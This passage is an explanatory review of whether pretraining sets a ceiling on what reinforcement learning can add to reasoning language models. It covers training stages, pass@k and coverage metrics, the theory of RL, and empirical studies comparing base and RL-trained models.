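# Does pretraining set a ceiling on reasoning models, and which training compute matters?

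## What is the pretraining ceiling, and what do the training stages do?

The pretraining ceiling is a hypothesised limit on reasoning models, which are large language models (LLMs) that work through a problem in writing before answering. Developers first pretrain such a model to predict text, which produces a base model. They later apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The hypothesis is that RL cannot take a model far beyond what its base supports. If so, progress in reasoning would follow progress in pretraining, and a developer with a weak base model could not catch up by spending more on RL. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) brought the idea to prominence in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which argued that the base model limits what current RL can achieve.

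The answer affects how developers split their training budgets and whether a company behind in pretraining can improve its models another way. Forecasters need it to choose which trend to extrapolate. A rule that counts only one kind of training compute could lead regulators to miss ability that a developer added with the other kind.

### The stages of training

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. The text already contains that token, so nobody has to label the data.

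Most frontier developers disclose little about their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released the data for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of their training. The larger model has 32 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of crawled text, academic papers and other sources.

Midtraining still uses next-token prediction but changes the data. Olmo 3's developers chose 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total, to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. They also included example instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for the later stages. Further training on long documents let the model handle texts of up to about 65,000 tokens, which matters because written reasoning can be very long.

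Midtraining is loosely defined. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives a working definition of it as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that mixes specialised data with general text. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, treat it as a distinct stage with its own aims, including reasoning and coding. "Base model" normally means the model after midtraining, so a "pretraining" ceiling depends partly on a small body of data that developers chose carefully with RL in mind.

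Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next in most recipes. The model trains on prompts paired with example answers, written by people or by other models, and learns to predict each answer token by token. Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, trained on synthetic examples that included long reasoning. When the example answers come from another model, usually a stronger one, SFT becomes a form of distillation. This complicates any test of the ceiling because distillation can bring in methods that the base model never had, so a developer who distils first and then applies RL cannot credit the whole improvement to RL. The Olmo 3 developers also added a round of preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one in each pair relatively more likely.

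The last stage is RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a coding task with unit tests. The developer does not need a worked solution. The model makes several complete attempts at each problem, called rollouts. The checking program gives each rollout, which may be thousands of tokens long, a single reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A training algorithm then makes the tokens in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed rollouts less likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

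RLVR therefore involves both generating rollouts and updating the model, and generation takes far more computing. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured both for Olmo 3 in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. Rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, with a maximum of 32,768, and the chips that updated the model sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for new rollouts. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model still took far more computing than the Think version's preference tuning and RLVR combined, at about 1.05 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) compared with roughly 97,000.

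Some developers skip SFT and apply RL directly to the base model, which researchers call zero RL. This gives the cleanest comparison because the two models differ only in RL. Yue and colleagues used zero RL for mathematics, but for code they started from instruction-tuned models, so the "base" in those comparisons had also learned from example answers. To interpret a claim about what a base model can do, readers need to know which training stages came before the comparison.

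### Why reasoning costs compute at answer time

The written reasoning of these models is called chain of thought. Instead of having to produce the answer to 17 × 24 at once, a model using it can write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. Each intermediate result becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so the model can use it in later steps.

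A model runs its network once for every token it writes, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes at least fifty times as much computation as a direct answer of 200 tokens. Users pay more and wait longer for the reasoning, which is why the Allen Institute also released an Instruct version of Olmo 3 that answers without it.

RL often changes how long a model reasons as well as how well, so a higher score after RL can reflect both better parameters and more computation per question. A fair comparison at least gives both models the same token limit. Yue and colleagues allowed base and RL-trained models up to 16,384 tokens per answer in their main mathematics tests.

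### Pretraining loss: measuring the base

A base model is usually measured by its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, defines this as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next.

Take the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", count each word as one token, and start from "Paris". The probabilities below are invented.

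| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| capital | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| of | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| France | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The logarithms add up to 4.54, and dividing by five gives a loss of 0.91. A perfect predictor would score 0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 2.5, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. If a better model gave "capital" a probability of 0.20 and left the rest unchanged, the loss would fall to 0.77.

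In practice, developers average the loss over a large body of text that they kept out of training. The result depends on the choice of text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose another tokenizer split "capital" into "cap" and "ital", and the model gave "cap" a probability of 0.10 and then "ital" a probability of nearly 1. The total loss would stay at 4.54, but the average over six tokens would be 0.76. The loss would look much better even though the model predicted the sentence no better. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points to such differences as an obstacle to comparing developers. OpenAI measured the loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) on one fixed set of text from its own codebase, as *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain,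 2026) explains.

Loss does not depend on the RL stage, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It also does not directly measure success at tasks. Raschka notes that a model can give common text patterns a high probability and still answer a question wrongly. The separation from RL is useful for the ceiling debate because researchers can measure the strength of the base model on its own and then ask how closely the finished model's abilities follow it.

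### Pass@k and the ECI: measuring what models can solve

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a problem is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, so its pass@1 is 0.1%. The chance that it fails 1,024 times in a row is 0.999^1,024, or about 0.36, so it solves the problem at least once in about 64% of batches of 1,024 attempts. Anyone who tried it only a few times would conclude that the problem was beyond it. If RL then raised the success rate to 50%, it would make common a correct solution that the model could already produce. This is called sharpening, and to users it would look like a new ability. To distinguish sharpening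 from abilities that RL actually adds, researchers look at coverage, the share of problems in a test that a model solves at least once in many attempts.

When k is large, a model can score well on pass@k by guessing. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, blind guessing is right once in 1,000 attempts on average, which gives it a 64% chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the reasoning by hand, and they put more trust in coding tasks, where a program that passes every unit test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Pass@k also does not measure everyday usefulness, because a user with 1,024 answers and no program to check them would not know which one to believe.

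Pass@k works on one test at a time. To compare finished models across several years, researchers need a broader score, because the tests that separated models in 2023 are too easy for those of 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. In the formula that Epoch AI uses, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

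1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The statistical fit finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the published results at once.

The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of 2025 at 150. It puts the original GPT-4 of March 2023 at about 126, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of June 2026 at about 162. The effect of a ten-point rise on a model's score depends on the benchmark. A rise from 140 to 150 should lift the score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

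### Three claims that people run together

The claim that pretraining sets a ceiling can mean any of three things, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

The strict ceiling claim is that RL cannot make a model solve any problem its base model could not already solve in a feasible number of attempts. The claim needs a limit on attempts because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even randomly drawn tokens would eventually produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts. They treat 128 or 1,024 attempts as realistic. Better pass@1 scores do not contradict the strict claim, because sharpening alone can produce them. A counterexample would be a problem that the base model fails on every attempt in a very large sample and that the RL-trained model regularly solves, by valid reasoning and without having learned the method through distillation. The sample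 has to be large because a model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts still has about a 5% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row.

The practical ceiling claim is that RL can add abilities, but the strength of the base model mainly determines how far RL can take it. One new skill would not refute this. If the claim is right and researchers give the same RL to several bases of different strength, the finished models should rank in roughly the same order as their bases. The claim would be weakened if a weak base caught up with a strong one through extra RL, without distillation from a stronger model, or if models with nearly the same pretraining loss on the same text ended up with very different ECI scores because of their RL. Such cases are hard to isolate outside the laboratory because developers tend to improve their data, base models and RL at the same time.

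The allocation claim is that an extra unit of compute does more good in pretraining than in RL. It does not follow from either of the other two claims, though its supporters often present it as a consequence of them. Suppose the strict ceiling held, and a base model solved thousands of valuable problems once in 1,000 attempts. Using RL to raise those success rates to 50% could still be the best use of extra compute, even though it would add nothing to coverage. Conversely, RL might have no ceiling and still be a poor use of compute if each new skill took an enormous number of rollouts. To test the allocation claim, a developer would start from one recipe, add the same amount of compute to pretraining in one run and to RL in another, and compare the finished models. If the model with extra RL were better, the claim would be false for that recipe, though it could still hold for a developer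 that already uses far more compute on RL.

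## Why might reinforcement learning be bounded by the base model?

The theoretical argument for a ceiling starts from the fact that RL can make a correct answer more likely only after the model has written that answer itself. In supervised fine-tuning, somebody supplies the correct answer, so training can raise its probability even if the model would never have produced it.

### Learning only from what the model samples

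Most RL for language models uses policy gradients. In the simplest version, the model writes an answer y to a problem x, receives a reward r, and changes its parameters w by

w ← w + η · r · ∇ log p(y | x).

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model gave to its answer, ∇ log p is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest, and η is the step size. If the reward is 0, the parameters don't change, and an answer the model never wrote doesn't enter the formula.

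Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used variant, compares several rollouts on the same problem. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct rollout has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one has about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero because every reward equals the average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight are correct, but then the model has little left to learn from that problem.

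If each rollout succeeds with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G, as Zhou (2026) explains in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. This is the same arithmetic as pass@k. The last column below assumes 10,000 tokens per rollout, roughly the average for Olmo 3.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that a group of 8 contains a success | Tokens generated per success, on average |
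|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 10 billion |

Larger groups help only in proportion to the compute they use. If one rollout in a million succeeds, a group of 1,000 contains a success only about 0.1% of the time.

This failure occurs in practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from RL training, describes a run on a task far beyond the base model, where the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. Less extreme cases waste part of a run. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and relative test performance. Poor performance may itself explain some of that correlation, since a worse model fails more often.

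Rewarding good intermediate steps may not help when the base model never solves the task. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested four RL methods on a graph puzzle, including two that score individual steps and one designed to encourage varied attempts. The model received a list of connections describing a star with ten branches of ten nodes each, and had to give the path from the centre to a named end point. The base model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, never solved it, and none of the four methods raised its success rate above zero. The model did learn the task with all four methods on a star with three branches of three nodes, where its success rate started at about 20%.

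The step-scoring methods failed because they estimate a step's value by running rollouts from it and counting successes. There were no successes, so every step scored equally low. Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models, which solved the hard puzzle about 65% and 85% of the time, to score steps for one of the methods. About half or more of the steps then produced a signal, but the model being trained still failed, often by repeating characters until it reached the length limit.

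Checking every step perfectly could in principle remove the limit set by the base model. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analysed a simplified language model with a vocabulary of k tokens and answers N tokens long. Where the base model does no better than guessing, RL that checks only the final answer may need a number of checks that grows like k^N. Checking each token reduces this to roughly N × k. In one experiment, k was 32 and N was 128, so k^N was about 10^192 and N × k was 4,096. The base model had a success probability below 10^−12 on four of the 32 clusters of problems. RL on final answers improved none of these four, while RL with step checks raised their average success probability. The proof assumes that each problem has a single correct answer and that the checker can correctly judge every partial answer. Real mathematics problems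 have many valid routes, and few programs can determine whether a partial argument will lead to a solution.

### What a penalty for leaving the base allows

Many RL recipes subtract a penalty when the model moves away from its base. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, write the objective as

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

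where π is the model in training, π_ref is the base and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π / π_ref). It is zero when the two models agree. For each problem, the distribution that maximises this objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it vanishes when π equals π*.

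With rewards of 1 and 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β), leaves the wrong ones unchanged, and then rescales them all to sum to 1. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and β is 0.145. The multiplier is then about 1,000, and the success rate rises to about 50%. If the base model solves it once in a million attempts, β has to be about 0.072 to reach the same result. If the base model gives every correct answer a probability of zero, the success rate stays at zero for any β.

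The formula allows very large changes, although it is often taken as proof of a ceiling. Prakash and Buvanesh give 0.001 as the current standard setting for the penalty. Using that value for β gives a multiplier of about 10^434, which would make almost any correct answer nearly certain. So the practical difficulty is finding the answer during training, since the formula describes an ideal optimum that takes every possible answer into account.

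Foster and colleagues define a coverage coefficient as the largest ratio between the probability that the optimal model assigns to an answer and the probability that the base model assigns to it. If a problem has one correct answer, and its probability has to rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the ratio is 500. They prove, for a simplified class of models, that any algorithm that explores by sampling must draw a number of answers that grows at least in proportion to this coefficient, up to a limit set by β. Better exploration can greatly reduce how many answers need grading, but it cannot reduce the number of draws below this minimum. On this account, RL needs more computation when the base model is weak, and at some point it needs too much to be practical.

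### "The Invisible Leash"

A language model gives every finite string, including any correct answer, some chance of appearing, because its last step, the softmax function, converts scores into positive probabilities. A claim that the base model sets a strict ceiling must therefore specify a limit on the number of attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, accept this but argue that many correct answers are so improbable that they won't appear in any realistic number of samples.

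Wu and colleagues therefore replace "possible" with "accessible". A question is accessible if the chance of a correct attempt exceeds some small threshold, which they test by checking whether a model solves it within a fixed number of attempts. RL can move a question above or below the threshold. The "leash" in the paper's title means that current methods work mostly among answers the base model already produces at a noticeable rate. In their tests, the models lost more questions than they gained. They do not claim that escape is impossible, and they changed the subtitle from *Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin* to *Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin*.

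The ideal reweighting cannot produce these losses. Wu and colleagues prove that it multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor of at least one, so pass@k can never fall. Zhou attributes the losses to training on small groups. While a hard problem yields only failures, updates from other problems keep changing the shared parameters, which can make a rare correct answer even rarer before the model first samples it.

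The threshold also affects how to interpret an apparent breakthrough. A problem that the base model solves once in 100,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of being solved in a test of 1,024 attempts. An RL run that generates millions of rollouts on similar problems could find such a solution and make it more likely. The model would then appear to have gained a new ability, although the base model could have found the answer with more attempts. Sampling settings can also change the result. Wu and colleagues used a common setting that discards the least likely tokens, keeping only the top 95% of probability at each step, which gives some strings a probability of exactly zero.

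### How pretraining brings answers within reach

If RL depends on what the base model can sample, we need to explain why learning to predict text lets the model sample correct solutions at all. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical answer. It defines a model's "coverage profile" at N as the share of responses, drawn from the training data's distribution, that are at least N times as likely under that distribution as under the model. These are the responses the model misses, so a lower value is better.

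Suppose a proof makes up 10% of the responses to a problem in the data, while the model writes it in 0.01% of attempts. The ratio is 1,000, so the model misses this proof at N = 100 but covers it at N = 10,000. Chen and colleagues prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N sampling to succeed, where a system draws N answers and keeps the best. When a program checks the answers, success at Best-of-N is the same as pass@N.

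Next-token training improves the profile because its loss is logarithmic. Each response that the model misses at level N adds at least log N to its loss, compared with a model that matches the data perfectly, so a model that misses many responses cannot be the best fit to the data. The main theorem shows that the share of missed responses shrinks as the training data grow, with little or no dependence on answer length. The total loss on an answer, by contrast, tends to grow with length, and a prediction based on it alone would imply that longer answers need exponentially more attempts.

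This supports the idea that pretraining prepares a model for RL, but it weakens the case for measuring that preparation by pretraining loss. Loss is an average, while coverage depends on the rare responses to which the model gives far too little probability. In a graph-reasoning experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model's overall fit to the data kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse. The theory also assumes that good solutions already appear in the data with reasonable frequency, so it gives no guarantee for problems that no text comes close to solving. Its firm results concern Best-of-N, and Chen and colleagues say that the role of coverage in GRPO is "less well understood".

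### Easier problems change what the model samples

The reweighting formula treats each problem separately and keeps the base model fixed, but in actual training one set of parameters handles every problem, and each round of rollouts comes from the updated model. Learning on one problem can therefore raise the success rate on another from near zero to a level high enough to learn from.

Prakash and Buvanesh showed this with the puzzle that all four methods had failed to solve. They mixed in an equal number of smaller stars, each with five branches of five nodes, and left the plain RL algorithm unchanged. The model learned to solve the large stars. A model trained with RL on only the smaller stars solved about 65% of the large ones.

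Adding easier problems helped only when they taught a skill that carried over to the hard ones. When the easier problems had two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which is useless on a star with ten branches. When they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look the answer up in the list and never needed to backtrack. In both cases it mastered the easy half of the mixture but still solved none of the hard half. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all the sizes, the model learned the hard puzzle without anyone having to pick the right difficulty.

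This is the most direct answer to the zero-signal argument, although it comes from one small model and one artificial task. None of the base model's rollouts solved the large stars in training, which suggests that it could not solve them, but its success rate may have been too small to detect. The method also needs some problems that the base model can already solve, and intermediate problems that lead from those to the target. A stronger base model can start with problems closer to the target. Whether pretraining sets a practical ceiling therefore depends largely on how often developers can find or create the intermediate problems.

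### AlphaZero and why language is harder

DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had first learned to imitate human players. AlphaZero shows that earlier training does not always set a ceiling on RL.

Board games, however, avoid the zero-signal problem almost entirely. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, and the program knows the rules exactly, so it can search ahead before it moves. Every game ends with a result. The program plays against a copy of itself, so even when it moves at random, it wins about as often as it loses and gets useful feedback from the first games. Its opponent improves at the same pace, which automatically provides the path of gradually harder problems.

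In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) judge that learning from experience alone is not yet practical for language models, because the number of possible actions is enormous and an untrained model would almost never earn a reward. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1,000 possible 200-token answers, nearly all of them gibberish. The difficulty of a mathematics problem does not adjust to the solver's ability, and a checker that returns only pass or fail gives a near miss the same score as gibberish. Pretraining makes the model much more likely to produce text that resembles reasoning, and some of those attempts succeed.

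Shen and colleagues also trained their own chess models in the same stages as language models, with pretraining on human games, then SFT, then RL on puzzles. On hard puzzles, RL brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent before, but it also reinforced some wrong ones. For language, some researchers are trying to recreate the rising difficulty of self-play by having models write their own practice problems. This still requires a reliable way to check the answers and a model that can pose sensible problems, an ability that currently comes from pretraining.

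## Do models trained by reinforcement learning solve problems their base models cannot?

Researchers can test the strict ceiling claim by giving a base model and its RL-trained version many attempts at the same problems. If RL only raises the chance of producing solutions the base model could already find, the trained model should win on a single attempt, and the base model should catch up as both get more attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Later studies found some problems that seem to become solvable only after RL, but they usually found more that the trained model could no longer solve.

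### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues mostly tested models that other groups had trained and released. For mathematics, they used base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Most of the RL versions were trained with GRPO on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024, which has 30 hard problems from an American high-school competition. For code, they used two further models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and for visual mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images.

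Both models in each pair used a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens more strongly than the model's raw probabilities do, and the common top-p cut-off of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. The base models' prompts had no worked examples, although such examples usually help a base model answer in the right format.

The RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Two stronger RL-trained models, Oat-Zero and DAPO, were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 with one attempt, but they also fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

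Average scores don't show whether a trained model gained some problems and lost others, so Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. That problem is a possible counterexample to the strict claim that trained models solve no problems their starting models cannot, although the starting model might also have solved it with more attempts.

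The choice of RL algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base with six algorithms on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested the results on 821 others. The base solved 10.2% of these with one attempt and 69.1% within 256. The six trained models solved between 23.8% and 28.1% with one attempt, and between 67.0% and 69.7% within 256. Three of them therefore scored slightly above the base even at 256 attempts. A clear loss of coverage appeared only when training with GRPO went on for longer:

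| GRPO training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps brought most of the improvement in pass@1 and lowered coverage by less than a point. The next 300 raised pass@1 by about three more points but lowered coverage by more than four. Using 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight kept coverage slightly higher, as did sampling the trained model at a higher temperature to restore some variety, but coverage stayed below the base model's in both cases.

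Distillation had the opposite effect. A Qwen model trained on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, stayed well above its base no matter how many attempts both had. That comparison changed the training data as well as the method. Wu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, using the same 7-billion-parameter base and the same problems for SFT and RL. SFT kept or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while RL reduced it on four. On Minerva, RL led by 41% to 36% with one attempt, but SFT led by 67% to 55% with 256. A model of this size can evidently learn to solve more problems than its base does if it is trained on solutions to learn from.

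These results support the strict claim for the recipes tested, but a fall in total coverage can't prove it. If a trained model solves five problems that its base can't but fails twenty that its base can solve, its coverage is lower, yet those five problems are still counterexamples to the claim.

### Are the base model's correct answers real solutions?

The crossing curves matter only if the base model's rare successes come from valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that these successes do.

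For the first, Yue and colleagues took two AIME problems, drew 16 answers to each from both models, and measured how predictable the RL-trained model's answers were under the base model. The answers had low perplexity, similar to that of the base's own more typical answers, so they concluded that the trained model's reasoning already lay within the base's range. But two problems are a small sample, and perplexity averages over all tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one step to which the base gives a probability of 1 in 1,000. That step raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only about 0.7%. The solution could therefore have low perplexity even if the base would almost never produce that step.

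Their hand check is more convincing. They read each model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that the base model could guess without reasoning, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

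Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that lucky answers nevertheless explain why the curves cross. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the final answer are correct. If a base model reaches the right answer by valid reasoning in 0.1% of attempts and by faulty reasoning in another 1%, its pass@1,024 is almost 100%, but its CoT-pass@1,024 is 64%.

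There were too many answers to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge them and checked some of its judgments themselves. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with its DAPO-trained version, a pair that Yue and colleagues had also tested. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead under CoT-pass@k at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

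They also give a reason why rewarding answers alone should improve the reasoning. Suppose valid reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, faulty reasoning does so with a lower probability β, and a share p of the rollouts reason validly. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage of a valid rollout is

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and p = 0.05, this comes to about 2.2, while the average faulty rollout gets about −0.12. Training therefore favours valid reasoning even though the checking program never looks at it. The proof assumes that the group contains both successes and failures, so it has no bearing on problems that the base never solves.

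If the judge is right, the higher score at 1,024 attempts means that the trained model validly solved at least one problem that the base model did not, which would contradict the strict claim at this number of attempts. But a chain must be complete as well as logical to count as correct, so a base model that has the right idea but skips steps may lose credit for poor presentation. Luck also can't explain the coding tests, in which Yue and colleagues found the same crossing.

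### Longer training and much larger samples

Another reply, from Liu and colleagues at Nvidia in 2025, is that earlier RL experiments concentrated on subjects such as mathematics, where base models were already well trained, and stopped before the model had explored much. Their recipe, ProRL (for "prolonged RL"), trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself, and they periodically replaced that copy with the current model so that the model could keep changing. They reported that the trained model solved problems that its base model never solved.

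Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested it with up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and up to 16,384 on puzzles. They found that the base model already had some of the abilities that had seemed new. In one puzzle, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. ProRL solved 96% of the hard versions with one attempt and the base model solved 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them. In a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% and the base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other types of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts.

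Wu and colleagues counted gains and losses question by question for several released models:

| RL-trained model | Parameters | Solved only after RL | Solved only before RL | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5 billion | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 8 | 23 | 501 |
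| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Of ProRL's 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the argument that RL can add more where pretraining did less. Some evidence suggests that the gains reflect more than luck. On the olympiad questions that the first version of ProRL gained, the trained model predicted DeepSeek-R1's written solutions better than the base model did, with a perplexity of 1.28 compared with 1.41.

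These gains are the best candidates for counterexamples among the released models, but some are stronger evidence than others. A question is listed in the "only after RL" column if the base model never solved it and the trained model solved it even once in thousands of attempts, and a single success could easily be chance. The three puzzle types on which ProRL kept its lead are harder to dismiss, because the lead holds across many questions and many attempts.

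### Problems chosen because base models fail them

Base models solve nearly all problems in common mathematics tests within 1,024 attempts, which leaves little room for RL to improve on them. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) therefore built *MATH-Beyond*, a benchmark of problems that base models fail.

They began with 53,682 problems from two public collections. Grading errors can make a problem look unsolvable, and they found seven kinds, such as a program that reads only the first of several boxed answers. To avoid these errors, they kept only questions with whole-number answers and dropped multiple-choice questions and those that needed a picture. They then selected problems that a 7-billion-parameter distilled model had failed 16 times, and kept the 184 for which one of two stronger OpenAI models reproduced the recorded answer. They gave 21 open models, each with up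 to 8 billion parameters, 1,024 attempts at each problem. Of the 184 problems, 181 went unsolved by at least one model, and 41 by all 11 models that they classed as base models.

The problems cover ordinary high-school topics, and GPT-5's ratings of their difficulty for people had a median of 4 out of 10. They are hard for these particular models because of what the models tend to write.

ProRL's two versions solved 8% and 10% of the 115 problems that their base had failed, again with 1,024 attempts each. DeepScaleR, another model trained from that base, solved 5%. Skywork-OR1, whose training encouraged more varied attempts, solved 21% of the 99 problems that its own base had failed. Two Qwen3 models that learned from a stronger teacher's solutions did far better, with 59% and 66%. The training set-ups differ, so the comparison with RL is rough. Mayilvahanan and colleagues take the gap as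 a sign that small models can learn these solutions but current RL fails to find them.

Any gain above zero literally contradicts the strict claim at 1,024 attempts, but the way the benchmark selects problems inflates the gains. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts can easily fail all 1,024, which would put the problem on the benchmark's list of failures, and then solve it in a second batch with no further training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise users to retest the base model before applying RL, but the percentages above are based on the original failures. Some of the smaller gains may therefore come from problems that the base model failed by chance.

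### Early gains and later losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems through a training run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They then tested it on 976 problems from three other benchmarks. The base model had failed 265 of these problems in all 256 attempts.

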